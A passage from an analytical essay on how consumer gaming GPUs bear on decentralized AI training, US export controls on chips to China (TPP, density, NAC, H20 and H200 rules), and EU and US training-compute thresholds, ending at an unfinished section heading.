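*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training step in a data centre can take less than a second. Ordinary training methods are therefore impractical over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

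### Training over many consumer cards

Researchers have made it possible to train models over the internet by sending much less data. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken eight V100s more than three months. In 2025, a public run trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

Pluralis Research went further in May and June 2026, when it trained Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues describe. The company split the model's layers into seven stages, so that each machine held only one stage, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage shared 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued.

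The run lasted 40 days and trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 3.08 × 10^22 operations. In total, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time. Of these, 55% had RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s, and the rest had professional cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own for most of the run, so volunteers with gaming cards provided only part of the computing.

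The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a cluster of H100s. Its utilisation was roughly a quarter by the paper's figures, while *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40% to 70% for the largest data-centre training runs. A quarter is surprisingly good for machines that join and leave over home connections.

Larger models trained over the internet have relied on data-centre chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, with scores comparable to Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, 15 times as many as for Pluralis-8B. But each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, far more computing power than a gamer would have.

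Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less training compute than frontier models. The compute used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will catch up this decade, because the projects would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. Training also becomes less efficient as more machines are combined. In experiments with one popular method, the efficiency lost in going from one machine to eight was equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in compute, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 machines gives a sixfold cut.

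Consumer cards may be better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, because machines can generate attempts separately and exchange little data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Gaming cards as substitutes for data-centre GPUs

A government or company could also buy gaming cards in bulk and connect them in one building. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied this possibility for China in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024). The paper draws on simulations of stockpiling up to 2035, a literature review, and interviews with experts on distributed computing.

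IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price and a third of the speed, gaming cards would still provide over three times as much training per dollar, before counting the extra machines, space and electricity.

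IAPS considered three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** Chinese buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if limits on Chinese chipmaking worked and US policy on gaming cards changed little.
- **Massive investment:** buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and used it as an upper bound.
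- **Improved enforcement:** buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of their cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. IAPS expected such a stockpile to be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing power as it anticipated for GPT-5. But the stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

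The flagship RTX 5090 has since lost this cost advantage because its price rose. At launch, it cost about a thirteenth of the H100's estimated 2025 price and offered 2.8 times the H100's rated 16-bit training speed per dollar. By November 2026, it cost a quarter of that price and offered slightly less speed per dollar than the H100.

The speed estimate also looks too favourable to gaming cards, at least on paper. The H100 is rated at 4.7 times the speed of the RTX 5090 in the 16-bit mode used for training, and the B200 at almost 11 times. IAPS was estimating real training speed, which also depends on memory and the links between GPUs, but data-centre GPUs are ahead on both. Its forecast for 2035 implies that the gap widens by only two-thirds in ten years. The gap would widen almost eightfold if rated speed kept doubling every 1.7 years in data-centre GPUs and every 3.4 years in gaming flagships,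 as it has since tensor cores arrived.

Chinese buyers have also obtained computing power from other sources, as IAPS said they might. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Matching it would take about three million RTX 5090s, based on rated 16-bit training speed. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen in September 2026.

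The supply of Chinese-made chips was the most important uncertainty in the IAPS analysis, since a good supply would leave little reason to stockpile gaming cards. Huawei has produced large numbers of its Ascend AI chips, but according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it sustained production through 2024 and 2025 with more than 2.9 million chip dies obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to take over.

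No one has publicly tested the GPT-4 forecast. Training Pluralis-8B took about 1/650 of the 2 × 10^25 operations typical of GPT-4's generation. The training ran over volunteers' home connections, which are much slower than the links a stockpile in one building would have, so it is weak evidence against the forecast.

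## How US export limits on chips apply to gaming cards

To send a gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China, an exporter needs a US licence or must qualify for an exception. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, so NVIDIA makes slower versions of its flagship for Chinese buyers. US officials set the 4,800 threshold in 2022 with data-centre chips in mind. It began to apply to gaming cards a year later, when officials removed a different part of the rule.

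### Testing a card against the limits

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sorted chips into two groups by TPP and performance density. A chip belongs to a group if it meets either condition in that group's row.

| Group | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
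| 3A090.a (most powerful) | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (less powerful) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Testing a card takes four steps:

1. Find the highest TPP. For the RTX 5090, the tensor cores' dense speeds give 419 × 16, 838 × 8 and 1,676 × 4, which all come to about 6,704. The ordinary cores give only 104.8 × 32, or about 3,350.
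2. Divide the TPP by the chip's area. The RTX 5090's chip measures about 750 square millimetres, so its density is 8.9.
3. Check whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If not, and if its TPP is below 4,800, a clause called Note 2 takes it out of the entry altogether, whatever its density.
4. If the chip is still in the entry, look for a licence exception. The one for gaming cards is called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC).

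The RTX 5090 fails the third step because of its TPP, so its exporter must use NAC or apply for a licence. Cards that pass may still need a licence because of another entry or because of who the buyer is.

For most gaming cards, the outcome depends on the third step. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card, has a TPP of 1,976 and a chip area of about 263 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.5. Without Note 2, the card would be in 3A090.a, the same group as the H100. CSET has checked more than 900 products for total performance, density and data-centre marketing.

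### October 2022: two tests at once

BIS (2022) introduced the first limits to slow China's progress in supercomputing and military AI. The rule covered a chip only if its speed passed the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and its data transfer rate to other chips passed 600 gigabytes per second.

The two numbers closely match the specifications of NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020 that has a TPP of 4,992 and exchanges data over NVLink at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

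The RTX 4090 went on sale in the same month as the rule. Its TPP of 5,285 was already over the speed threshold, but the rule didn't apply because the card has no NVLink and communicates through the computer's expansion slot at about 64 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA used the transfer threshold in the same way for its data-centre products. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, the company sold China the A800 and H800, which had essentially the same chips as the A100 and H100 but slower links. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and both products had the same TPP as the originals.

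### October 2023: the limit reaches the RTX 4090

A year later BIS reported that chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the transfer threshold, kept the 4,800 threshold and added one for performance density. Companies had complained that speed could be calculated in several ways under the old wording, and BIS also replaced that wording with the current definition of TPP.

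The limit on density closes a loophole in a limit based on TPP alone. Without it, a company could split a chip design with a TPP of 6,000 into four chips of 1,500 and let the buyer connect them. Each small chip has a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density is the same. The rule exempts chips with a TPP below 1,600, so this particular split is still legal, but the buyer needs a great many chips and has to connect them.

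A designer can lower the density by using a large chip and switching much of it off. NVIDIA's H20, made for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 2,368 on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It falls just short of both conditions for 3A090.b, one of which starts at a TPP of 2,400 and the other at a density of 3.2.

Once the transfer threshold was gone, the RTX 4090 was 10% over the only threshold that still mattered for it. BIS almost certainly knew this, since the rule's heading for NAC refers to "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). BIS wrote Note 2 so that the wider limits would not "increasingly control" chips made for uses other than data centres. But the note has its own fixed threshold, so it protects fewer gaming cards with each generation.

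An exporter using NAC to ship to China needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. No shipment may go to a military user.

The exception for consumer cards is nearly useless for ordinary retail because BIS guidance allows only one end user per notification and bars distributors from taking part, while gaming cards normally reach buyers through distributors and shops. It better suits a company ordering hundreds of cards for itself. IAPS concluded in 2024 that Chinese buyers probably had partial legal access to such cards. It also cited news reports of Chinese workshops that added memory to gaming cards or rebuilt them to fit in data centres.

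### Versions for China

NVIDIA responded by bringing its flagship card under 4,800 TPP. The TPP figures below follow from the cards' core counts, clock speeds and advertised AI speeds. The densities use chip areas of about 609 square millimetres for the RTX 4090 family and 750 for the RTX 5090 family.

| Card | On sale | TPP | Density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
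| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | December 2023 | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,790 |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 | 1,790 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 | 1,344 |

For the RTX 4090 D, NVIDIA reduced the number of streaming multiprocessors from 128 to 114. At the same boost clock of 2.52 billion cycles per second, the card can perform 114 × 512 × 2 × 2.52 billion, or 294 trillion, FP16 operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives 4,707, which is 2% below the limit. The change also made games somewhat slower, because it removed ordinary cores along with the tensor cores.

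The RTX 5090 D needed a much larger cut of 29%. NVIDIA restricted the tensor cores rather than removing any cores, which lowered the advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. That figure is for sparse FP4, so the TPP is 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750, or 1% under the limit. The card still had all 21,760 ordinary cores, so games ran about as fast as on the full version.

All these cards would be in 3A090.a if NVIDIA sold them for data centres, since their densities are above 5.92. NVIDIA limited the L20, a data-centre card with the same chip design as the RTX 4090, to a TPP of about 1,910, which keeps its density just below 3.2. The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card, has about two and a half times as much TPP but needed no licence under the entry.

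### 2025: memory bandwidth

BIS issued two major rules in January 2025, neither of which changed the numerical limits for gaming cards. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists its other measures, including changes to NAC and new controls on the weights of some AI models. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it.

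The second, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), applies to companies that manufacture and package chips for others. They must presume that an advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved its designer. A little-known company that orders a gaming chip therefore can't avoid this presumption just by saying what the chip is for. This matters less to NVIDIA, whose products BIS knows well.

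In April 2025, BIS made a more important change for gaming cards through letters to individual companies. NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a licence to ship China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. The H20 had stayed below every published limit. It was weak at arithmetic but suited to inference, and the think tank IFP had warned that such a chip was also valuable for developing new models, because developers use inference to produce training data and run reinforcement learning.

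BIS doesn't publish such letters, but Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links to other chips and 1,700 for the two combined. If so, the RTX 5090 D was over the memory limit, even though NVIDIA had designed it to comply with the rules in force in January.

The RTX 5090 D V2, released in August, has the same TPP as the RTX 5090 D but a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth. Its memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second is 4% below the reported limit. Adding the expansion slot's 128 brings the total to 1,472, which is also below the reported limit of 1,700. This is good circumstantial evidence that the reported limits were right.

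The second cut was worse for AI users than the first. The original RTX 5090 D could generate text at about the same speed as the full card, because memory bandwidth sets that speed. The V2 is about 25% slower, and the 30-billion-parameter model that needs 25.4 gigabytes no longer fits in its memory.

### January 2026: the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. BIS published the terms the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Previously BIS would normally refuse a licence for such chips. It now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

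Both limits are well above the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. AMD's MI325X is closer to the limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The United States now has a published memory-bandwidth test, but BIS uses it to decide how to treat an application, not whether an exporter needs to make one.

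The conditions are demanding. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exports must not cause delays for American customers. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number the company has shipped to US customers. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter has to list remote users from China and seven other places.

An independent US laboratory also has to test samples from each shipment in the United States. This lets the government collect its share, because the chips will probably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country for testing, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

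An RTX 5090 is far below both new limits, so it can qualify for the same review. But a shop in Shanghai can't realistically meet these conditions for each gamer. A Chinese data centre may therefore be able to license an H200, which has 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090, more easily than a gamer can buy the full card.

### The rules in December 2026

BIS's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule had stayed in the regulations while BIS wasn't enforcing it.

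The limits for gaming cards are most likely still those of 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes in the November rule and mentions neither Note 2 nor NAC, which both predate the Diffusion Rule. The November rule removes several licence exceptions and undoes other amendments from January 2025, so exporters should check the current wording of NAC. The terms for the H200 come from a separate rule, and the text of the April 2025 letters is not public.

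On that reading, anyone sending a full RTX 5090 or RTX 4090 to China needs a licence or a successful NAC notification. The RTX 4090 D, the RTX 5090 D V2 and the original RTX 5090 D are outside 3A090. However, if BIS hasn't withdrawn the letters, their memory limit probably still blocks the original RTX 5090 D.

The November rule restored licence requirements for a long list of countries beyond China that BIS considers risky. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sold there may be resold to China. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The RTX 5090's TPP puts it in 3A090.a, so the new requirement appears to cover it too, unless an exception applies.

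The same rule limits remote use. Sending a chip to a data centre now requires a licence if the data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H200s or 1,790 RTX 5090s reach that total. The control covers only chips in the 3A090 entry and related ones, so if Note 2 is unchanged, it doesn't apply to a data centre filled with RTX 5080s. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

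### What TPP catches and what it misses

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a shorter number format doesn't raise it unless the format is unusually fast, like FP4 on Blackwell Ultra. This also makes it harder for a designer to get under the limit by removing formats. Disabling FP4 on the RTX 5090 would have left its FP16 TPP at 6,704, so NVIDIA had to slow every format to make the RTX 5090 D.

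TPP understates the training gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips, because it counts the gaming cards' faster mode, which keeps running totals in FP16. With FP32 totals, the RTX 4090's FP16 speed would give a TPP of only about 2,640. The H200 runs no slower with FP32 totals. Its TPP is 2.4 times the RTX 5090's, but its rated 16-bit training speed is 4.7 times as high.

The largest omission from the limits is memory. An RTX 5090 has 2.8 times the TPP of an H20, but the H20 has three times the memory and reads it more than twice as fast, so it is clearly better for generating text with a large model. Density doesn't correct this, because it measures only computing power per unit of chip area. The 2022 rule did measure the speed of links between chips, which matters for large training runs, but BIS dropped that measure to stop NVIDIA from selling fast chips with slightly slower links.

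### When ordinary cards reach 4,800

The flagship passed 4,800 in October 2022, the month BIS introduced that limit. Both trend lines fitted to the flagships, with and without the GTX 1080 Ti, reach 4,800 in spring 2023. BIS therefore set its limit for exceptional chips at almost exactly the level of the best gaming card.

Cheaper cards are still some way below the limit. The table is based on the TPP of 2025 cards, calculated from their advertised AI speeds, and on the assumption that TPP in each class will double every 3.1 years, as it has for flagships since 2018.

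| Card | TPP | Gain needed to reach 4,800 | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 1.3× | May 2026 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 1.7× | mid-2027 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 2.4× | early 2029 |
| RTX 5060 | 1,228 | 3.9× | mid-2031 |

Cards are released in generations, so they will cross the limit later than these dates. If the next generation launches in 2028 and follows the trend, the successors to the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti will exceed the limit, and the successor to the RTX 5070 will be slightly below it. A mid-range card would then cross the limit in the following generation, perhaps around 2030.

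The limit could take longer to cover an average gamer's computer, because the mid-range cards most people can afford have improved more slowly than NVIDIA's flagships. The RTX 2070 of 2018 had a TPP of about 1,010, and this class took more than six years to double. At that rate, it will not reach the limit of 4,800 until 2033.

### Holding the limit still

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how far the limits hold China back by comparing the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that NVIDIA could export. The leading chip was the B300, with a TPP of 56,000. Under the 2025 rules, whose relevant limits date from 2023, the best exportable chip was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, so the gap was 23.6-fold. It fell to 3.54-fold after the H200 decision. The 2022 rules would have produced the same gap, because they allowed the H800.

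The gap in TPP per dollar was smaller, falling from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. The researchers assume that the controls work and that no other country sells comparable chips.

The 23.6-fold figure depends on the measure. At FP8, which avoids the B300's unusually fast FP4 mode, the B300 is 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Its memory bandwidth is only about twice the H20's. The gap also changes with new chips. NVIDIA's preliminary 16-bit speed for Rubin corresponds to a TPP of 64,000, four times the H200's.

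As chips improve, a fixed export limit widens the US lead without further decisions. Officials who want the largest possible lead therefore have a reason to leave the limit alone. American export policy used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead, which meant raising the limits as technology advanced. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected that approach and called for "as large of a lead as possible". If data-centre chips keep doubling in FP16 speed every 1.43 years and the H200 remains the best chip allowed for export, a 3.5-fold gap will grow to 15-fold in three years.

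Del Sozzo and colleagues see little evidence that the gaps export limits create on paper will last, and cite Britain's failed attempt to stop its textile machinery from spreading abroad. A restricted country has more reason to build its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. They mention DeepSeek, which trained on H800s and adapted its software to the chips' slower links. They also rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, although they put Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025 and expect it to fall to 2.2% in 2027.

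Gaming cards show the drawbacks of a fixed limit more clearly. The full RTX 5090 has 1.4 times the TPP of the Chinese version. If the next flagship gains as much as the RTX 4090 did, it will have a TPP of about 15,400, and NVIDIA will have to remove more than two-thirds of that to sell it in China. Officials at a bureau that IAPS already considered understaffed would also have to watch many more exporters and buyers. During the first rule's comment period, a member of Congress passed on a company's warning that Chinese and other foreign products would replace ordinary American ones.

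The objection is weaker if gaming cards add a lot to China's AI computing power, because a limit that covers more of them each year is then useful. IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers can work around any technical definition proposed so far. But it also wanted BIS to refuse exceptions for future gaming cards that are well suited to large AI workloads.

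These positions conflict mainly because the rule uses 4,800 both to identify the most powerful data-centre chips and as the point at which Note 2 stops exempting gaming cards. BIS could keep the data-centre threshold at 4,800 and raise the gaming threshold to, for example, 7,000. The entry would then no longer cover the full RTX 5090, while the L20 would still have to stay below a density of 3.2.

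## How cheaper computing changes the reach of training-compute thresholds

In 2017, a developer needed about $2 million worth of flagship gaming cards to do 10^23 operations in 90 days. By January 2025, about $310,000 worth was enough. The European Commission now uses that number of operations to help decide which models count as general-purpose AI. As the price falls, more developers can afford to cross a training-compute threshold.

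### The thresholds in December 2026

| Operations | Rule | Proposed | Fixed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | late 2023 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | April 2025, as 10^22 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | – | October 2023 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
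| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's resulting duties: notifying the Commission, testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Negotiators added the threshold late in 2023, more than two years after the Commission proposed the Act.

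The 10^23 figure is an indicative threshold from the Commission's guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has lighter duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025 and added its frontier-AI rules through amendments dated 5 September (California Legislature, 2025). The governor signed it on 29 September (AGORA database, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

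New York took longer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers reportedly agreed to change it (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*). The replacement text became law on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and the state opened its registration portal in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

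California and New York add a revenue test to their compute thresholds, which the EU's 10^25 threshold lacks. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", but the heaviest duties fall only on "large" ones, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In California, a smaller frontier developer has to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as a large developer does. Cheaper computing can therefore turn a small company into a frontier developer, but the company becomes a large one only if its revenue also passes $500 million.

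The rules also differ in which computing they count. Both state laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU includes the generation of synthetic data as well. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That argument is much weaker now, because developers put far more computing into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

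### From operations to cards and dollars

At 40% utilisation, one RTX 5090 does about 7.2 × 10^18 training operations a day, or 6.5 × 10^20 in 90 days. Reaching a threshold of 10^23 operations in that time would therefore take about 153 cards.

The table multiplies the number of cards by the launch price of $1,999 and by the November 2026 price of $6,599.

| Threshold | RTX 5090s for 90 days | At the launch price | At the November 2026 price |
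|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 150 | $310,000 | $1.0 million |
| 10^25 | about 15,000 | $31 million | $101 million |
| 10^26 | about 150,000 | $310 million | $1.0 billion |

These figures don't account for the limits on linking gaming cards, which would make the two larger runs impractical, or for the computers that house the cards. The number of cards needed is inversely proportional to both time and utilisation, so a developer who can wait a year needs only a quarter as many. Pluralis Research achieved roughly 25% utilisation over the internet, and at that level a run of 10^23 operations would take about 245 cards instead of 153.

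The same calculation gives about 2,800 cards for the GTX 1080 Ti of 2017, which does 11.34 trillion operations per second in FP32. At $699 each, they would have cost $1.98 million. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about $275,000 over 90 days, compared with $34,000 for the RTX 5090s.

The purchase price of the cards also overstates the cost of a single run, because the cards still work afterward. If they last three years, a 90-day run uses up about a twelfth of their value. On that basis, 10^25 operations cost $2.5 million at the launch price or $8.3 million at the November price, plus about $3.4 million for electricity.

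In practice, a developer aiming for 10^25 FLOP would use data-centre chips. By this calculation, it would need either about 3,250 H100s, which would cost about $85 million at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 price of $26,000 each, or about 1,430 B200s.

So a well-funded university group, a small company or even volunteers can reach 10^23 operations. Covenant-72B, the largest of the models described earlier that were trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10^23, though on data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B took less than a third of 10^23.

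No household is close to reaching the training-compute thresholds. A workstation with eight RTX 5090s would need almost five years to do 10^23 operations. Doing it in 90 days with eight cards would require cards 19 times as fast, which would arrive around 2038 if flagships keep doubling in speed every 3.1 years. Reaching 10^25 would take decades longer. Gaming cards make computing cheaper at the bottom of the market, but the developers who cross 10^25 or 10^26 will be companies with data centres for a long time.

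### Where a threshold sits between money and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model that shows why hardware and algorithms affect a threshold differently. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations. Those operations produce a model with performance p, such as a given accuracy on a test:

b = f_h(i)

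p = f_a(b)

The function f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for the efficiency of training algorithms. Both improve over time. Applying f_a to the output of f_h gives performance p as a function of money i, p = f_a(f_h(i)).

A training-compute threshold is a fixed value of b, the amount of compute that f_h relates to investment and f_a relates to performance. When hardware gets cheaper, f_h improves and a smaller investment reaches the threshold, so more developers cross it. When algorithms get better, f_a improves and a model just below the threshold performs as well as one above it used to.

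Both kinds of progress have the two effects that Pilz and his co-authors describe. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. Suppose $30 million of chips can do 10^25 operations in 90 days, and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI found for data-centre chips. Three years later, $9 million of chips can do the same, and a company that still spends $30 million can do 3.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

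This is why the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead even as everyone else gains access to what they had before. They have also raised their spending faster than others, and some keep their best algorithms secret. But smaller developers catch up on tasks where a larger budget barely improves results. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for improvement.

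Better hardware and better algorithms can together cut training costs very quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years would have lowered the cost only to about $250. Better algorithms presumably account for most of the remaining drop.

### What cheaper hardware does not change

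Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware changes who can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but not what that model can do. Under the AI Act, the Commission is to amend the Act's thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", as if both had the same effect. Heim and Koessler call the mention of hardware ambiguous and think it may reflect a misunderstanding.

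One argument for raising a threshold when hardware gets cheaper is that more and smaller developers would otherwise have to comply, and regulators would have to oversee them all. The law firm Orrick writes in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that advances in computing could bring more developers into the California law's scope. But raising the threshold for this reason exempts models that are as capable as before, so regulators save effort by accepting more risk.

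I think the case for raising the threshold is even weaker when the calculation includes the number of developers, as it does in the earlier paper, which Heim also co-wrote.

As cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a given level of capability, accidents and misuse become more likely, and coordination between developers becomes harder. The total risk can therefore rise even though the risk from each model stays the same.

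As algorithms improve, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, including start-ups and academics, because they have the better algorithms too. Heim and Koessler regard this as a possible dilemma for regulators. They add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper bound on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, a model of a given capability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold could stay the same or even rise.

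### Algorithms move faster than hardware

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 13 months. The table compares this with the price-performance trends from earlier sections.

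| Trend | Doubling time | Gain in three years | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming flagships at launch prices | 3.1 years | 2× | 10 years |
| Data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 3.4× | 5.6 years |
| Algorithms, slow end of the range | 13 months | 7× | 3.6 years |
| Algorithms, central estimate | 8.4 months | 20× | 2.3 years |

Even the slow end of the range for algorithms is faster than the fast end of Epoch AI's range for data-centre chips, at which price-performance grows by 66% a year and doubles every 16 months. However, the algorithm estimate is from 2024, and its wide range shows how hard this kind of progress is to measure.

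New York will start applying the 10^26-operation threshold in January 2027, 38 months after the US order of October 2023 used the same number. At the central rate, algorithms improve 23-fold in that time, so a model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations in January 2027 would match one that took 10^26 in 2023. At the slow end of the range, it would take 1.3 × 10^25 operations. In either case, developers can now use far less computing than the threshold to build models that officials in 2023 would have expected to exceed it.

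Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a 15-billion-parameter model, scored 68.9% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2025. The original GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, answered well under half of the questions correctly. At six operations per parameter per token, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus would have needed 111 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, far more than developers normally use for a model of that size.

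Some of that progress comes from distillation, a technique developers often use to train small models on the output of larger ones. The small model's operation count then leaves out most of the computation behind its abilities. According to FRB's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the original text of New York's law also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The definition in the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause and relies on the 10^26 figure alone.

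### How many models will cross

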